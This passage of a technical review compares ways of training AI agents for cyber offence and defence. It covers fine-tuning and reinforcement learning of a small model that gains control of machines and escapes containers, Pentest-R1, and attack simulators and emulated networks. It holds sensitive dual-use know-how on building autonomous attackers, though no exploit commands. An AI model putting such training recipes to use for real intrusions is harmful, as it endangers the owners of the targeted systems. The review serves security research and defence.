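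*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related training methods, calls the resulting loss an imitation gap. This gap probably explains part of the 8-point difference, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning for the teacher that had the solution and left it on for the other teacher, so some of the difference could come from poorer reasoning in the recordings. With shortened reasoning, the student of the teacher that had the solution even did slightly better, though the margin was small enough to be chance.

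An agent can sometimes learn well from a teacher that has information the agent lacks. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a driving agent that saw only camera images and learned from a teacher that knew the true state of the scene. That case probably differs from Desk because a camera shows most of what the driving teacher knew, whereas nothing on Desk shows which login is live. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a hint is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. The write-ups that CTF-Dojo gave its teachers were risky by that standard.

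### A bonus for speed

Normann and colleagues also trained copies of the SFT model with four different rewards. All four paid for gaining control of the machine. Some added a bonus for needing few rounds, for taking little time, or for both. The researchers tested each copy at ten points during training, with 100 attempts on generated machines outside the training set:

| Reward | At the selected point | At the end of training |
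|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| Success and few rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Success and little time | 90% | 87% |
| Success, few rounds and little time | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training machines stayed high throughout, so the models were overfitting. The copies given a bonus for using few rounds often tried familiar attacks in their first reply, before they had any evidence of a weakness. Such guesses work when the same few weaknesses recur with familiar details, but fail on a machine where the details are new. A clone learns much the same habit from a teacher that knows the answer.

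Differences of a few percentage points mean little with 100 attempts, and the best of ten test results usually overstates a model's performance slightly. A fall from 90% to 75% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. It is less clear that counting rounds is worse than measuring time. The bonus for few rounds could add up to 1 point to the reward, while the bonus for little time could add at most 0.1, so a smaller bonus for few rounds might have done no harm.

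### The family it never practised

On the benchmark, the trained model succeeded in all 100 attempts on the ten machines from practised families. On the withheld family, where the agent has to break out of a container (an isolated compartment on the machine) and take over the machine itself, it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts with 20 rounds and 3 of 10 with 60.

In each failed attempt the agent found the vulnerability, and it usually gained full control inside a container. It then failed to get from the container to the host machine and repeated actions that had already failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B, an open model about eight times the size of PrivEsc-LLM, succeeded in all ten attempts with no special training. Normann and colleagues therefore suspect that the small model lacked enough knowledge of containers.

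One machine is weak evidence about transfer to unfamiliar weaknesses. Even for this machine, 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. But the result shows how much the overall score depends on the mix of machines. If half the benchmark had come from families the model had not practised on, and it had done equally badly on all of them, it would have scored 60% instead of 93.3%.

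The pattern also appears outside security. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning generalise well to new tasks in a familiar environment, but less dependably to new environments. This distinction matters for "held-out" tests, which may contain only new examples of familiar problems. PrivEsc-LLM had never seen the benchmark's passwords or file names, so it could not have memorised them, but it had practised finding almost every kind of weakness in the test.

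### Eight tasks out of 33

*Pentest-R1* fills one gap in the PrivEsc-LLM experiment, because one copy of its model learned only by practice. Its first stage uses the expert walkthroughs, and its second is online practice on capture-the-flag tasks. The published scores are percentages, but the benchmarks are small enough that counting tasks is clearer. A task counts as solved if the model managed it in at least one of three tries:

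| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| First stage only | 3 | 5 |
| Online practice only | 3 | 4 |
| Both stages | 8 | 6 |

The paper concludes that combining the stages is critical. On AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing exercises, the full method solved 8 tasks and one stage alone solved 3. If the two methods were equally good and their results were independent, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The evidence that the full method outperforms the untrained model, which solved 1 task, is stronger, because chance would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. On Cybench, adding the second stage to the first led to one more solved task.

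On AutoPenBench, the model trained in both stages completed 33.4% of the benchmark's listed intermediate steps, and the model trained in only the first stage completed 33.8%. These figures do not support the jump from 3 solved tasks to 8, but they are compatible with it, because an agent can solve a task without completing every listed step.

Even so, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites this experiment as showing that online practice is "essential", because a model trained with SFT alone did much worse. The full method does not use SFT, so that comparison changes two things at once. The experiment did not test SFT followed by online practice, the combination that worked for PrivEsc-LLM.

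The full method instead begins with a stage that the paper calls offline reinforcement learning. At each step of a walkthrough, the model receives everything up to that point and writes several new answers. A program scores each answer by how closely its action resembles the expert's, with extra points for correct formatting. Training then favours the answers that score above the group's average. The outcome of the attack does not affect the score, so this stage is closer to imitation with partial credit than to learning from recorded rewards.

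Partial credit may still be an improvement on SFT. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same idea on mathematics, with a reward for each step of

$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the amount of text that matches the expert's step and $T$ is the combined length of the two versions. If both are ten words long and six words match, the reward is 0.6. Plain SFT on about a thousand hard problems left their model worse than before. The reward for resemblance made it better, and adding ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers afterwards gave the best results. That is the same order as in *Pentest-R1*, which makes its small counts a little more believable.

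SFT trains the model to reproduce every word of the expert's reasoning, while this reward scores only the action and lets the model reason in its own way. The difference could matter a good deal for the walkthroughs, because another language model invented their reasoning afterwards. It may also help explain why SFT nearly doubled the success of PrivEsc-LLM but did nothing here. The PrivEsc-LLM recordings came from an agent that used the student's tools, saw what the student would see, and wrote down its reasoning as it worked.

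### Tool-using agents outside security

In the largest controlled comparison, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six sizes of one model to call software tools, using three public datasets. SFT, which trains on recordings, was the best method in 15 of 18 cases when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training data. When they came from a different dataset, reinforcement learning was best in 29 of 54 cases and SFT in 19, but the average difference between the two was less than one point. SFT followed by reinforcement learning was rarely best.

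No tool ran in this experiment. In both training and testing, a program compared the model's call with a reference answer, so the model could not see an error message and try again, or find a better answer than the reference. This is a fair test of whether reinforcement learning helps a model reproduce known answers, and apparently it doesn't help much. But the test leaves out most of what live practice is supposed to offer. Laskar and colleagues also put the combined method at a disadvantage by giving each of its stages only half the data.

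Smaller comparisons are more favorable to reinforcement learning. On reasoning problems without tools, *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat SFT on every held-out task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. The SFT examples contained synthetic reasoning, as they did in *Pentest-R1*. In a project on chemistry tools, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) found that a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning helped at least as much as the reinforcement learning did, which agrees with PrivEsc-LLM.

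The studies disagree about which method works better, and much of the disagreement seems to come from the quality of the recordings and whether the practice was interactive. SFT is hard to beat when good recordings cover the situations in the test, but practice can add more when the agent has to respond to results it could not predict.

### New skills or more reliable ones?

A model that does better after practice may have learned to do something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by giving each model 64 attempts at every question. They treated a question as beyond a model's ability if the model failed all 64 attempts.

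In one study, researchers trained one copy of a model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions, which the model had to answer by searching a small set of documents. They then tested the models repeatedly on 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The untrained model answered 77 of these at least once, the SFT model 73 and the reinforcement learning model 81. But on a single attempt, the untrained model did slightly better than the reinforcement learning model, at 36.3% against 33.5%. Reinforcement learning widened the range of questions the model could sometimes answer but did not make it more dependable, the reverse of what sceptics of the method would expect.

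Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be luck. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift towards strategies the model already had. The contrast with SFT is stronger, since the reinforcement learning model could answer nine questions that the SFT model could not, and the reverse was true of only one. In 64 attempts at a question, the SFT model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 before training and 45 after reinforcement learning.

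Zhai and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training method, because both copies were trained on the same questions. But they built the SFT examples from annotations that mark which documents contain the answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the SFT model's weakness comes from imitation in general or from imitating examples built with that information.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, put a model from before and after reinforcement learning into identical situations and scored each version's next action. The trained model chose the better action in 43% of situations in a grid-navigation game and 47% in a programming task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 66% and 67%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained model finished the game in 51% of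 attempts and the untrained one in 39%. Training had taught the model to recover from mistakes, as one would expect from the argument about compounding errors, but had not improved its ordinary moves.

Recovery takes time, so the trained model's advantage depended on how many turns it had. With the full number of turns, it solved 59.0% of the programming tasks in at least one of eight tries, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, while the untrained model solved 34.0%.

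PrivEsc-LLM's most impressive results came when time was short, which seems to contradict this. Within five rounds it succeeded in 78.3% of attempts, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The reward used in training probably explains much of that result. On the generated test machines, the copy rewarded only for success solved 50% within five rounds, and the copy with a bonus for finishing quickly solved 67%. Zhu and colleagues got a similar effect without a bonus by varying the number of turns allowed during training. Their model then solved 38.1% of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns, and its performance with the full number did not suffer.

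The PrivEsc-LLM results also suggest that practice mostly made the model more reliable on machines it could already beat. Of the 17 successes that practice added on the benchmark, 11 came from two machines that the SFT model had beaten in 4 and 5 of its ten attempts, and 4 more came from machines it nearly always beat. Practice did more than speed the model up, though, because in the repeat test the SFT model reached only 82.5% when it had 60 rounds, while the model that had practised reached 90.0%.

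On this evidence, recordings from a capable agent that sees what the student sees can give a small model most of the behaviour it needs, and practice then teaches it to finish attacks and recover from mistakes. In a long attack, it is hard to distinguish a new skill from a more reliable one. A model that knows every step but completes the sequence once in a thousand attempts can't usefully carry out the attack, and practice can make it succeed often enough to be useful without teaching it any new steps. Practice is much less effective at supplying knowledge the model lacks. The last 2 of PrivEsc-LLM's 17 added successes came on the container machine, which the SFT model had failed ten times out of ten, but two successes are too few to tell a new skill from luck.

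## The case for training in simulators

PrivEsc-LLM trained on one machine at a time. Training on a whole network takes much longer. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a small virtual network on which one attempt lasted 20 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a million consecutive attempts would take 38 to 57 years.

Simulators remove most of that wait. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiniCAGE, a faster version of an existing simulator. With 100 simulations running in parallel on a single processor, it was about 950 times as fast as the original. Bates and colleagues later compared rewards on MiniCAGE's 13-machine network. Faster attempts also allow better experiments. Bates and colleagues could repeat every training run 25 times, and Li and colleagues could use their simulator to try algorithms, rewards and stopping rules that were not feasible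 to try on the emulated network.

An agent training in a simulator cannot damage a real system. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes CyberBattleSim, a simulator that runs no machine code and so performs no real exploits. Microsoft presents this abstraction as a safeguard because agents trained there cannot be used directly on a real network, though this is also the main drawback for anyone who wants to use them.

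Simulated networks are also easy to vary, because a researcher can add a machine by editing a text file. Each new emulated network takes work to build. The defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained in a simulator partly because the researchers had built only one virtual network and wanted to save it for testing.

Oesch and colleagues warn that a research group may need a year or more to build a training simulator, and that the simulator may still be too unrealistic for agents trained in it to work on a real network.

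### Four simulators and what they omit

NASim, short for Network Attack Simulator, models machines with known weaknesses, along with the scans and exploits an attacker can use on them. Its developers meant it for quick tests of algorithms. According to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, the agent's list of actions contains the address of every machine, even when the rest of the network is hidden. This keeps the list at a fixed length, which suits an ordinary neural network. On the office network, the list would include Vault while the agent was still on Desk, so the agent would never have to find out that Vault exists.

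CyberBattleSim simulates an intruder who has taken over one machine and is starting to move to others. Each weakness is a rule that specifies where it applies, how likely an attack on it is to succeed, and what the attacker gains, such as a login or control of a machine. The simulator has no real network traffic, and its basic defender detects intrusions with preset probabilities and reinstalls the affected machines. On one sample network, a person needs about 50 actions to win at the first attempt, while the best strategy takes about 20. Because that network never changes, a player can memorise the winning sequence. Microsoft therefore trained an agent on a network of 4 machines and tested it on one of 10 with the same structure. The agent did very well because it chose its actions based on features such as a machine's software, not the machine's number.

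CybORG comes from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) defines each action twice, once as a rule with preconditions and effects for the simulator and once as a command for a matching emulated network. The simulator tracks individual files and connections so that fewer actions succeed in simulation but fail on real machines. CybORG became widely known through the CAGE challenges, which are public competitions to build a defender. MiniCAGE is a copy of the network from the second challenge.

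Emerson and colleagues found bugs in that network. It treated one decoy as another, only some kinds of exploit reliably affected the defender's reward, and some compromises never appeared in the defender's observations. They think these bugs probably shaped the strategies that defenders learned. They also ran six pairings of attacker and defender in both MiniCAGE and CybORG, and the rewards matched almost perfectly. This shows that MiniCAGE behaves like CybORG, but not that either behaves like a real network.

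Defenders in the second CAGE challenge also couldn't patch, disconnect or reconnect a machine. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added these actions in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, and agents still learned policies about as good as those learned without them. They note that nobody uses agents trained in CybORG, or in any similar simulator, in day-to-day operations.

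In Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, the defender sees only alerts from simulated detectors, which can miss an attack, distort it or raise a false alarm (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*). In many other simulators, the defender reads the true state of the network, which makes it a perfect detector. Cyberwheel's attacker follows a preset sequence of stages. As of 2024, the developers had not yet moved a trained defender to an emulated network. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Cyberwheel as a combined simulator and emulator, but cautions that its results depend on particular scenarios and on assumptions about the detectors.

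### A faithful copy can still pose the wrong task

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between a training environment and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the imitation network and the real one, including differences in their machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when a designer turns the network into a learning task by deciding what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how time passes and what earns a reward.

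As an example of the virtualisation gap, suppose the real Share is sometimes busy and refuses a correct login one time in ten. In a simulator where correct logins always work, a refusal always means the login is out of date, so the agent learns never to retry it. On the real network, the agent would abandon a correct login in a tenth of its attempts and get stuck on Desk.

Imitating users matters just as much when training a defender. If only intruders log in to the simulated Share, the defender can earn a perfect score by disconnecting Share at every login, which in a real office would prevent everyone from opening files.

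The modelling gap can appear even if the simulated Share behaves exactly like the real one. The simulator has to store which login works, and a careless designer might include that entry in the agent's observations. Workshop participants called such information "magic" observations. The agent would then pick the right login every time and average 93 points instead of 92.5. The higher score would be misleading, because the agent would have no reason to learn what to do after a failed login and couldn't observe which login works on a real machine.

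Something similar seems to have happened in CybORG. One attacker left out a routing step it needed to get past a firewall in the emulated network. Standen and colleagues think it had learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that the emulator did not provide.

Running real software narrows the virtualisation gap but does not fix a badly designed task. Even an agent trained on a production network would depend on someone's choice of observations and rewards. Time is especially hard to model. Most simulators let attacker and defender take turns, while on a real network everyone acts at once and an action may take seconds or minutes. Simulated attempts also end after a set number of steps. A defender trained on short attempts learns to favour short-term gains, but a patient intruder may wait for months.

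Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its essential structure, then checking the simulator's outcomes against real software, as *NASimEmu* does. They are wary of building a moderately detailed simulator from scratch, because it can be needlessly complex and still reproduce the real behaviour incorrectly.

### Training on many versions of a network

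A defender trained on one simulated network can do much worse on another that differs only slightly. Wolk and colleagues took second place in the second CAGE challenge with a defender that combined many trained policies. Its total score was −57, where 0 is perfect. They then swapped the names and operating systems of two office servers, and the score fell to −172. Each position in the defender's input stood for one particular machine, and the decoys it had learned to place on that machine worked on only one operating system.

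Wolk and colleagues consider such a swap unlikely in practice, since an organisation usually knows what its own servers run and is more likely to be unaware of some of the routes between them. When they gave the attacker extra routes, the score fell only to −71. They also tested an attacker that wasted moves by breaking into machines it already held. Simple scripted defenders did better against this attacker, but the trained defender lost 38% more points than against the original, apparently because the behaviour was unfamiliar.

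One remedy is domain randomisation, which comes from robotics. The designer varies the simulator so much during training that the real world looks like one more variation. In the busy file server example, if some simulated networks occasionally refuse a correct login, the agent can learn to try again before giving up. A second try takes 1 point off the agent's score and may save an attempt worth more than 90.

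Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, combined this idea with meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly. An attacker first practised on a virtual machine with one known weakness, and the program saved what its scans revealed as a simulated copy. A language model then wrote variants of the copy with different open ports, services and software versions, and human experts checked that they were plausible. Finally, the policy trained on the variants by the following method:

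$$\phi_i'=\phi+\alpha\nabla_\phi J_i(\phi),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi+\beta\nabla_\phi\sum_i J_i(\phi_i')$$

$\phi$ is the policy's initial parameters, $J_i$ is its expected reward on variant $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the updates. The left-hand update trains the policy briefly on one variant. The right-hand update then changes $\phi$ so that the policy does better *after* such brief training. Ordinary training on the variants would improve $J_i(\phi)$, the reward before the left-hand update.

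The researchers did this separately for 20 weaknesses. For each one, they prepared three further virtual machines with the same weakness but a different configuration, and tested the attacker on them with no more training. Breaking in earned 1,000 points, and the last column gives the average loss of reward compared with the original machine:

| Training | Success on altered machines | Reward lost |
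|---|---|---|
| April, an earlier method by the same group | 14% | 990 |
| PPO on the original machine | 44% | 624 |
| With 3 simulated variants | 83% | 172 |
| With 5 simulated variants | 92% | 52 |
| With 8 simulated variants | 91% | 61 |

Strikingly few variants were enough. The comparison does not show whether the variety or the meta-learning was responsible, because the researchers tested no agent that had only one of them. The test machines also differed from the original in the same kinds of detail that the language model had varied. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to ignore differences its designers expect, but much weaker evidence that it can ignore differences they overlook, such as a login limit, which none of the variants contains.

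Agents needed more practice on a machine with a different weakness. An agent starting from scratch took an average of 67 minutes, and one trained with the full method took 40. These times exclude the earlier training, so the saving is worthwhile only if the agent goes on to learn several new weaknesses. Each test involved a single machine, with no network to cross and no defender. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these machines are somewhat idealised, and that decoys or network effects could cause problems in practice.

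### Letting recordings build the simulator

A designer can also avoid guessing how Share behaves by recording it. Li and colleagues call their system CyGIL. In it, an attacker acts on an emulated network, and a program turns the recordings into a simulator by counting:

$$P(o'\mid o,a)=\frac{C(o,a,o')}{\sum_{o''}C(o,a,o'')}$$

$C(o,a,o')$ is the number of times that action $a$, taken after observation $o$, led to observation $o'$. Suppose the recordings contain 40 attempts to use login B on Share, of which 36 succeeded and 4 failed because Share was busy. In the simulator, the login will then succeed 90% of the time, without anyone having to know that Share is sometimes busy or write a rule for it.

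The method has the same weakness as offline reinforcement learning, because the counts don't cover actions that nobody recorded. When the agent tries one, CyGIL returns its estimate of the most likely outcome, which for an attacker is usually no change. The agent also loses 8 points, instead of the usual 1, for an action it cannot carry out. It therefore tends to choose actions that were recorded often, much as it would under conservative Q-learning.

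To spend less time on recording, Li and colleagues alternated between the two environments:

1. An agent practised on the emulated network for 35.5 hours and made 113 attempts. It was still far from the best policy, but its attempts had become much shorter.
2. The program generated a simulator from these recordings in a few seconds, and a new agent trained in it for 29 minutes. It improved, but not to the best policy.
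3. That agent practised on the emulated network for about an hour and recorded better routes.
4. A second simulator included the new recordings. Another agent learned the best policy in it in 4 minutes, and followed the best course of action in all 50 tests on the emulated network.

The whole process took about 37 hours, compared with at least seven days for training on the emulated network alone. No recorded attempt had to follow the best route from beginning to end, because the simulator joined steps from different attempts, just as Q-learning joined the two recordings that met on Share.

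The 50 successes show that the simulator copied one network faithfully, but not that the agent could attack another, and a change to the firewall could make the recordings out of date. The counts also depend on what the agent observed, not on the network's true state. Suppose the recordings come from many copies of the office network, login A works in half of them, and the observations leave out earlier failures. If the recorded agents seldom tried A twice, A will work in the simulator about half the time at every try. An agent could then learn to keep trying A until it works, although A will never work on a network where it is out of date. Adding past failures to the observations would solve this, but it would also divide the same recordings among more situations, leaving fewer for each.

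### Translating between simulators

Even if two simulators model the same attack, an agent trained in one cannot normally act in the other, because its inputs and actions have different meanings there. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, argue that moving to a real network is a harder case of the same problem. Their solution places a translator on each side of the policy:

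$$a_B=\psi\big(\pi_A(\phi(s_B))\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts the new environment's state $s_B$ into terms that the old policy $\pi_A$ uses, and $\psi$ converts the policy's choice into an action $a_B$ that the new environment offers. The shared terms describe how far the attack has progressed on each machine, from discovery to data theft. The policy chooses "make progress on Share" rather than "try B on Share", and hand-written code determines the action.

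This makes the policy easier to transfer but leaves it fewer decisions to make. In the discovery stages, even its choice of machine has no effect on the action. Part of the skill that appears to transfer is therefore in the hand-written code.

The translated numbers may still be distributed differently, for instance because one computer network is larger. To correct for this, Saika and colleagues added an encoder, a small neural network that processes observations before the policy receives them. It trains against a second neural network, which is trained to identify which simulator an observation came from. The encoder learns to make observations from the two simulators indistinguishable while keeping enough information to reconstruct the originals. Training it requires only observations from random play, not rewards or successful attacks from the new environment.

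The researchers trained policies in Cyberwheel and tested them in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator whose developers include the *Hackphyr* researchers. Each figure for NetSecGame comes from three runs of 500 attempts, with no further training of the policy:

| Method | Success in Cyberwheel | Success in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | not reported | 0.2% |
| No alignment | 21.7% | 13.5% |
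| Hand-built features | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-built features and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Hand-built features more than tripled success in the new simulator, and adding the encoder did not increase it further. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder reduced the gap between the two simulators by 70%, from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3, but it did so by making the policy much worse in Cyberwheel, without improving it in NetSecGame. An operator who cares about results on the new network would have no reason to prefer the encoder here.

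The encoder looks far more useful on CyberBattleSim, which differs more from Cyberwheel. There the attacker had to take over eight machines. The policy with the encoder succeeded in all 20 attempts. Random play never succeeded, and neither did the policy without the encoder, which took over no machines.

This comparison probably exaggerates the encoder's contribution. The unsuccessful policy received CyberBattleSim's own observations, only reshaped to the right length, so the numbers didn't mean what they had meant in Cyberwheel. The successful policy had the stage-by-stage translation as well as the encoder, and the translation may account for much of its success. All 20 attempts were also on one chain of machines, and the researchers leave networks with branching routes to future work.

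Better translation addresses the modelling gap, but it cannot prepare a policy for a busy file server if no simulator used in training included one. Saika and colleagues themselves list mismatched software versions, delayed results and unpredictable services among the obstacles that simulators leave out.

The translated policies have not yet been tested for success on emulated machines. Instead, each policy was compared with one evaluated directly on the emulator, by how often it used five types of action. A score of 0 means the frequencies are identical. Policies translated from Cyberwheel and NetSecGame scored 0.087 and 0.085, and the original Cyberwheel policy, which never won, scored 0.111. The difference is small, and the measure ignores the order of actions. In the eight-step attack on the office network, the agent looked around twice, tried three logins, moved twice and opened the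 records once. Compared with that agent, one that took the same actions in a random order would score 0 but almost never reach Vault.

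## The case for training on running networks

The most direct way to prepare an agent for a busy file server is to train it on one. If Share is a virtual machine running real file-server software, it slows down and refuses logins under load even if nobody modeled this. Researchers who train agents this way argue that delays, partly failed actions and ordinary users are part of the problem the agent has to solve, and that an agent trained without them learns the wrong behavior.

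### What a simplified network leaves out

In a simple simulator, a defender that answers an alert by disconnecting Share does so in one turn, always succeeds and receives a fixed penalty. In an office, disconnecting Share cuts people off from their files, and programs that depend on it start to fail. On the eight-machine network where Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender, FOE-Dreamer, such failures also set off alerts. A defender trained where only intruders cause alerts could mistake these alerts for a spreading attack and disconnect more machines, causing still more alerts.

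Ordinary work can look like an attack even when the defender does nothing. On the same network, an administrator's routine health check produces the same traces as an intruder's discovery activity, and a backup job opens a session on a server while the intruder also has one open there.

Timing also changes which action is best. On this network, disconnecting a machine took less than a second and restarting one took two to six seconds. The defender chose a new action every five seconds, so a restart could still be under way when the next decision was due. FOE-Dreamer learned to disconnect rather than restart when the two were otherwise equivalent. It would have had no reason to learn this preference if every action took one turn. The agent's own computing time hardly matters, since the slowest defender that Wolk and colleagues timed needed about 28 milliseconds to choose an action.

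Designers can add these effects to a simulator if they know about them, so the main argument for training on real software is that it also produces effects nobody anticipates. Du and Kiekintveld encountered one when a lagging virtual machine caused the programs that imitate users to fall out of sync, and supposedly identical copies of the network behaved differently.

### What real actions cost

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PenGym*, measured how much slower real actions are. They took a three-machine network from the simulator NASim and built the same network from virtual machines, so that an attacker could take the same actions in both:

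| Type of action | Time in NASim (millionths of a second) | Time on virtual machines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (four actions) | 4 to 28 | 0.26 to 3.6 |
| Credential access | 23 | 1.2 |
| Privilege escalation | 21 | 13.2 |

Real actions in PenGym took roughly 50,000 to 630,000 times as long as simulated ones in NASim. But 100 training attempts took 113 seconds on the virtual machines and 45 in NASim, and on four other networks training took 1.5 to 2.9 times as long in PenGym. Training times differ so little because PenGym stores the result of an action the first time it succeeds and reuses it until training ends.

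The tests give a better idea of the full time an attempt takes, because the store was empty at the start of each test. A trained attacker needed about 43 seconds per attempt on the virtual machines and less than two thousandths of a second in NASim. At that rate, 100 attempts on the virtual machines would take about 72 minutes.

Nguyen and colleagues defend storing results by arguing that a human tester doesn't repeat a step that has worked. But storing results removes much of the reason for using real software. If Share accepts login B once, the agent gets that same result for the rest of training, however busy the real server becomes. After the first few attempts, the agent is mostly practising in a simulator made from one recording of each successful action.

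The benefit to the agent is doubtful too. The shortest route to the goal takes 6 steps. Attackers trained on the virtual machines needed about 8, and those trained in NASim needed about 12. Nguyen and colleagues partly blame NASim's random failures, but they had set the chance of success there to 99.9999%. Their other explanation, that one of the five NASim agents had trained badly and raised the average, is more convincing. Every trained agent reached the goal in all 20 tests, in both environments. The simulator already described this simple network almost completely, so training on real software could add little.

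### How many attempts fit into three days

Du and Kiekintveld gave their defender three days of training. An attempt lasts about eight minutes, so one network can provide

$$\frac{3\times 24\times 60}{8}=540\ \text{attempts.}$$

At 100 decisions per attempt, that makes 54,000 decisions. For comparison, the defenders in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) trained in CybORG for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 attempts of 200 steps each. *Trident* includes a conventional attacker that trained for 4 million steps. The table converts these budgets, and that of the 50-machine defenders that Bates and colleagues trained, into time on an emulated network at five seconds a step:

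| Agent trained in a simulator | Steps | Days on one network | Days on eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender in *Adaptive Policy Shaping* | 500,000 | 29 | 4 |
| Defender on 50 machines | 2,500,000 | 145 | 18 |
| Conventional attacker in *Trident* | 4,000,000 | 231 | 29 |

Du and Kiekintveld ran eight copies of their network at once, which raises the limit to 4,320 attempts. Restoring the machines after each attempt takes another 35 to 90 seconds, which lowers the limit to about 3,600 to 4,000, not counting pauses for computation. That is around 80% of the smallest budget in the table and a tenth of the largest. The comparison is rough because agents don't learn the same amount from a step in every environment, but it suggests that training on real software is possible, though slow. It also shows why the agent has to learn as much as it can from each attempt.

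### Practising on predictions

FOE-Dreamer does this with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the observations and rewards that follow an action. The model is trained on recorded attempts, and the defender can practise on its predictions without acting on a running network. CyGIL's simulator, built from counts, serves a similar purpose.

Training repeats three stages:

1. The current defender makes one attempt on each of the eight networks, and the program stores the results.
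2. The program updates the world model using the stored attempts.
3. The defender starts from recorded situations, practises on the model's predictions of what comes next, and updates its policy.

The policy gets most of its practice in the third stage. Returning to real machines exposes the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a decoy stops every intruder, the defender will come to rely on decoys, but they will fail in its next real attempts, and those failures can be used to correct the model.

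Suppose alerts jump just after the defender disconnects Share. The disconnection may have caused them, or the intruder, or somebody logging in elsewhere. A model that lumps all three together may credit or blame the defender for events it had no part in. FOE-Dreamer therefore keeps three separate summaries:

$$z_t\sim p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},u_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad u_t\sim p(u_t\mid u_{t-1}),\qquad \tau_t=f(\text{recent observations and actions})$$

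- $z_t$ covers what the defender can change, such as which machines are disconnected. Its prediction depends on the defender's last action, $a_{t-1}$.
- $u_t$ covers ordinary users and other background activity. Its prediction leaves out the defender's action.
- $\tau_t$ summarises the attacker's recent behaviour, as far as the defender's own observations reveal it.

The model uses all three to predict the reward, but the policy receives only $z_t$ and $\tau_t$, so random swings in user activity disturb its learning less. To train $\tau_t$, the researchers had the network predict the attacker's next action and target, using the correct answers as labels. They had these labels because they ran the attacker themselves, and the finished defender doesn't need them.

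The separation assumes that the defender's actions don't affect user activity. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that they do, because disconnecting a machine ends people's sessions. Even so, the summaries mostly contain the information they are meant to. A simple formula based on $u_t$ accounted for 72% to 79% of the variation in user activity, compared with only 14% to 18% for one based on $z_t$. The defender's action could be inferred correctly 71% of the time from $z_t$ and 21% of the time from $u_t$, compared with 17% by guessing.

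### Half the losses

Du and Kiekintveld tested the defender against two scripted attackers. The cautious one leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, and the bold one carries on if the prize looks valuable. Both the attacker's progress and disruption to users cost the defender points. The table gives the average loss per attempt after three days, over five training runs for each learning method. Rainbow and IQN are established reinforcement learning methods without a world model, and they had the same time and computing power:

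| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Without the separate summary of users | 62 | 48 |
| Without that or the attacker summary | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow and less than half as many as IQN. Against the cautious attacker, Rainbow and IQN stopped improving before the third day, while FOE-Dreamer was still getting better.

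The comparison is slightly uneven because FOE-Dreamer learned from the attacker's true actions and the other two methods did not. The version without either of the separate summaries tests the world model alone more fairly. It accounts for a little under half of the full system's improvement over Rainbow, 24 of 54 points against the cautious attacker and 18 of 38 against the bold one. With five runs each and results that varied widely between runs, a lead of that size could be chance, but the full system's lead is too large for chance to explain.

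A more serious gap is that no defender in the experiment trained in a simulator and then moved to this network. Three days on real software was enough to beat hand-written rules, but the experiment did not test whether the same effort spent on a good simulator would have done better.

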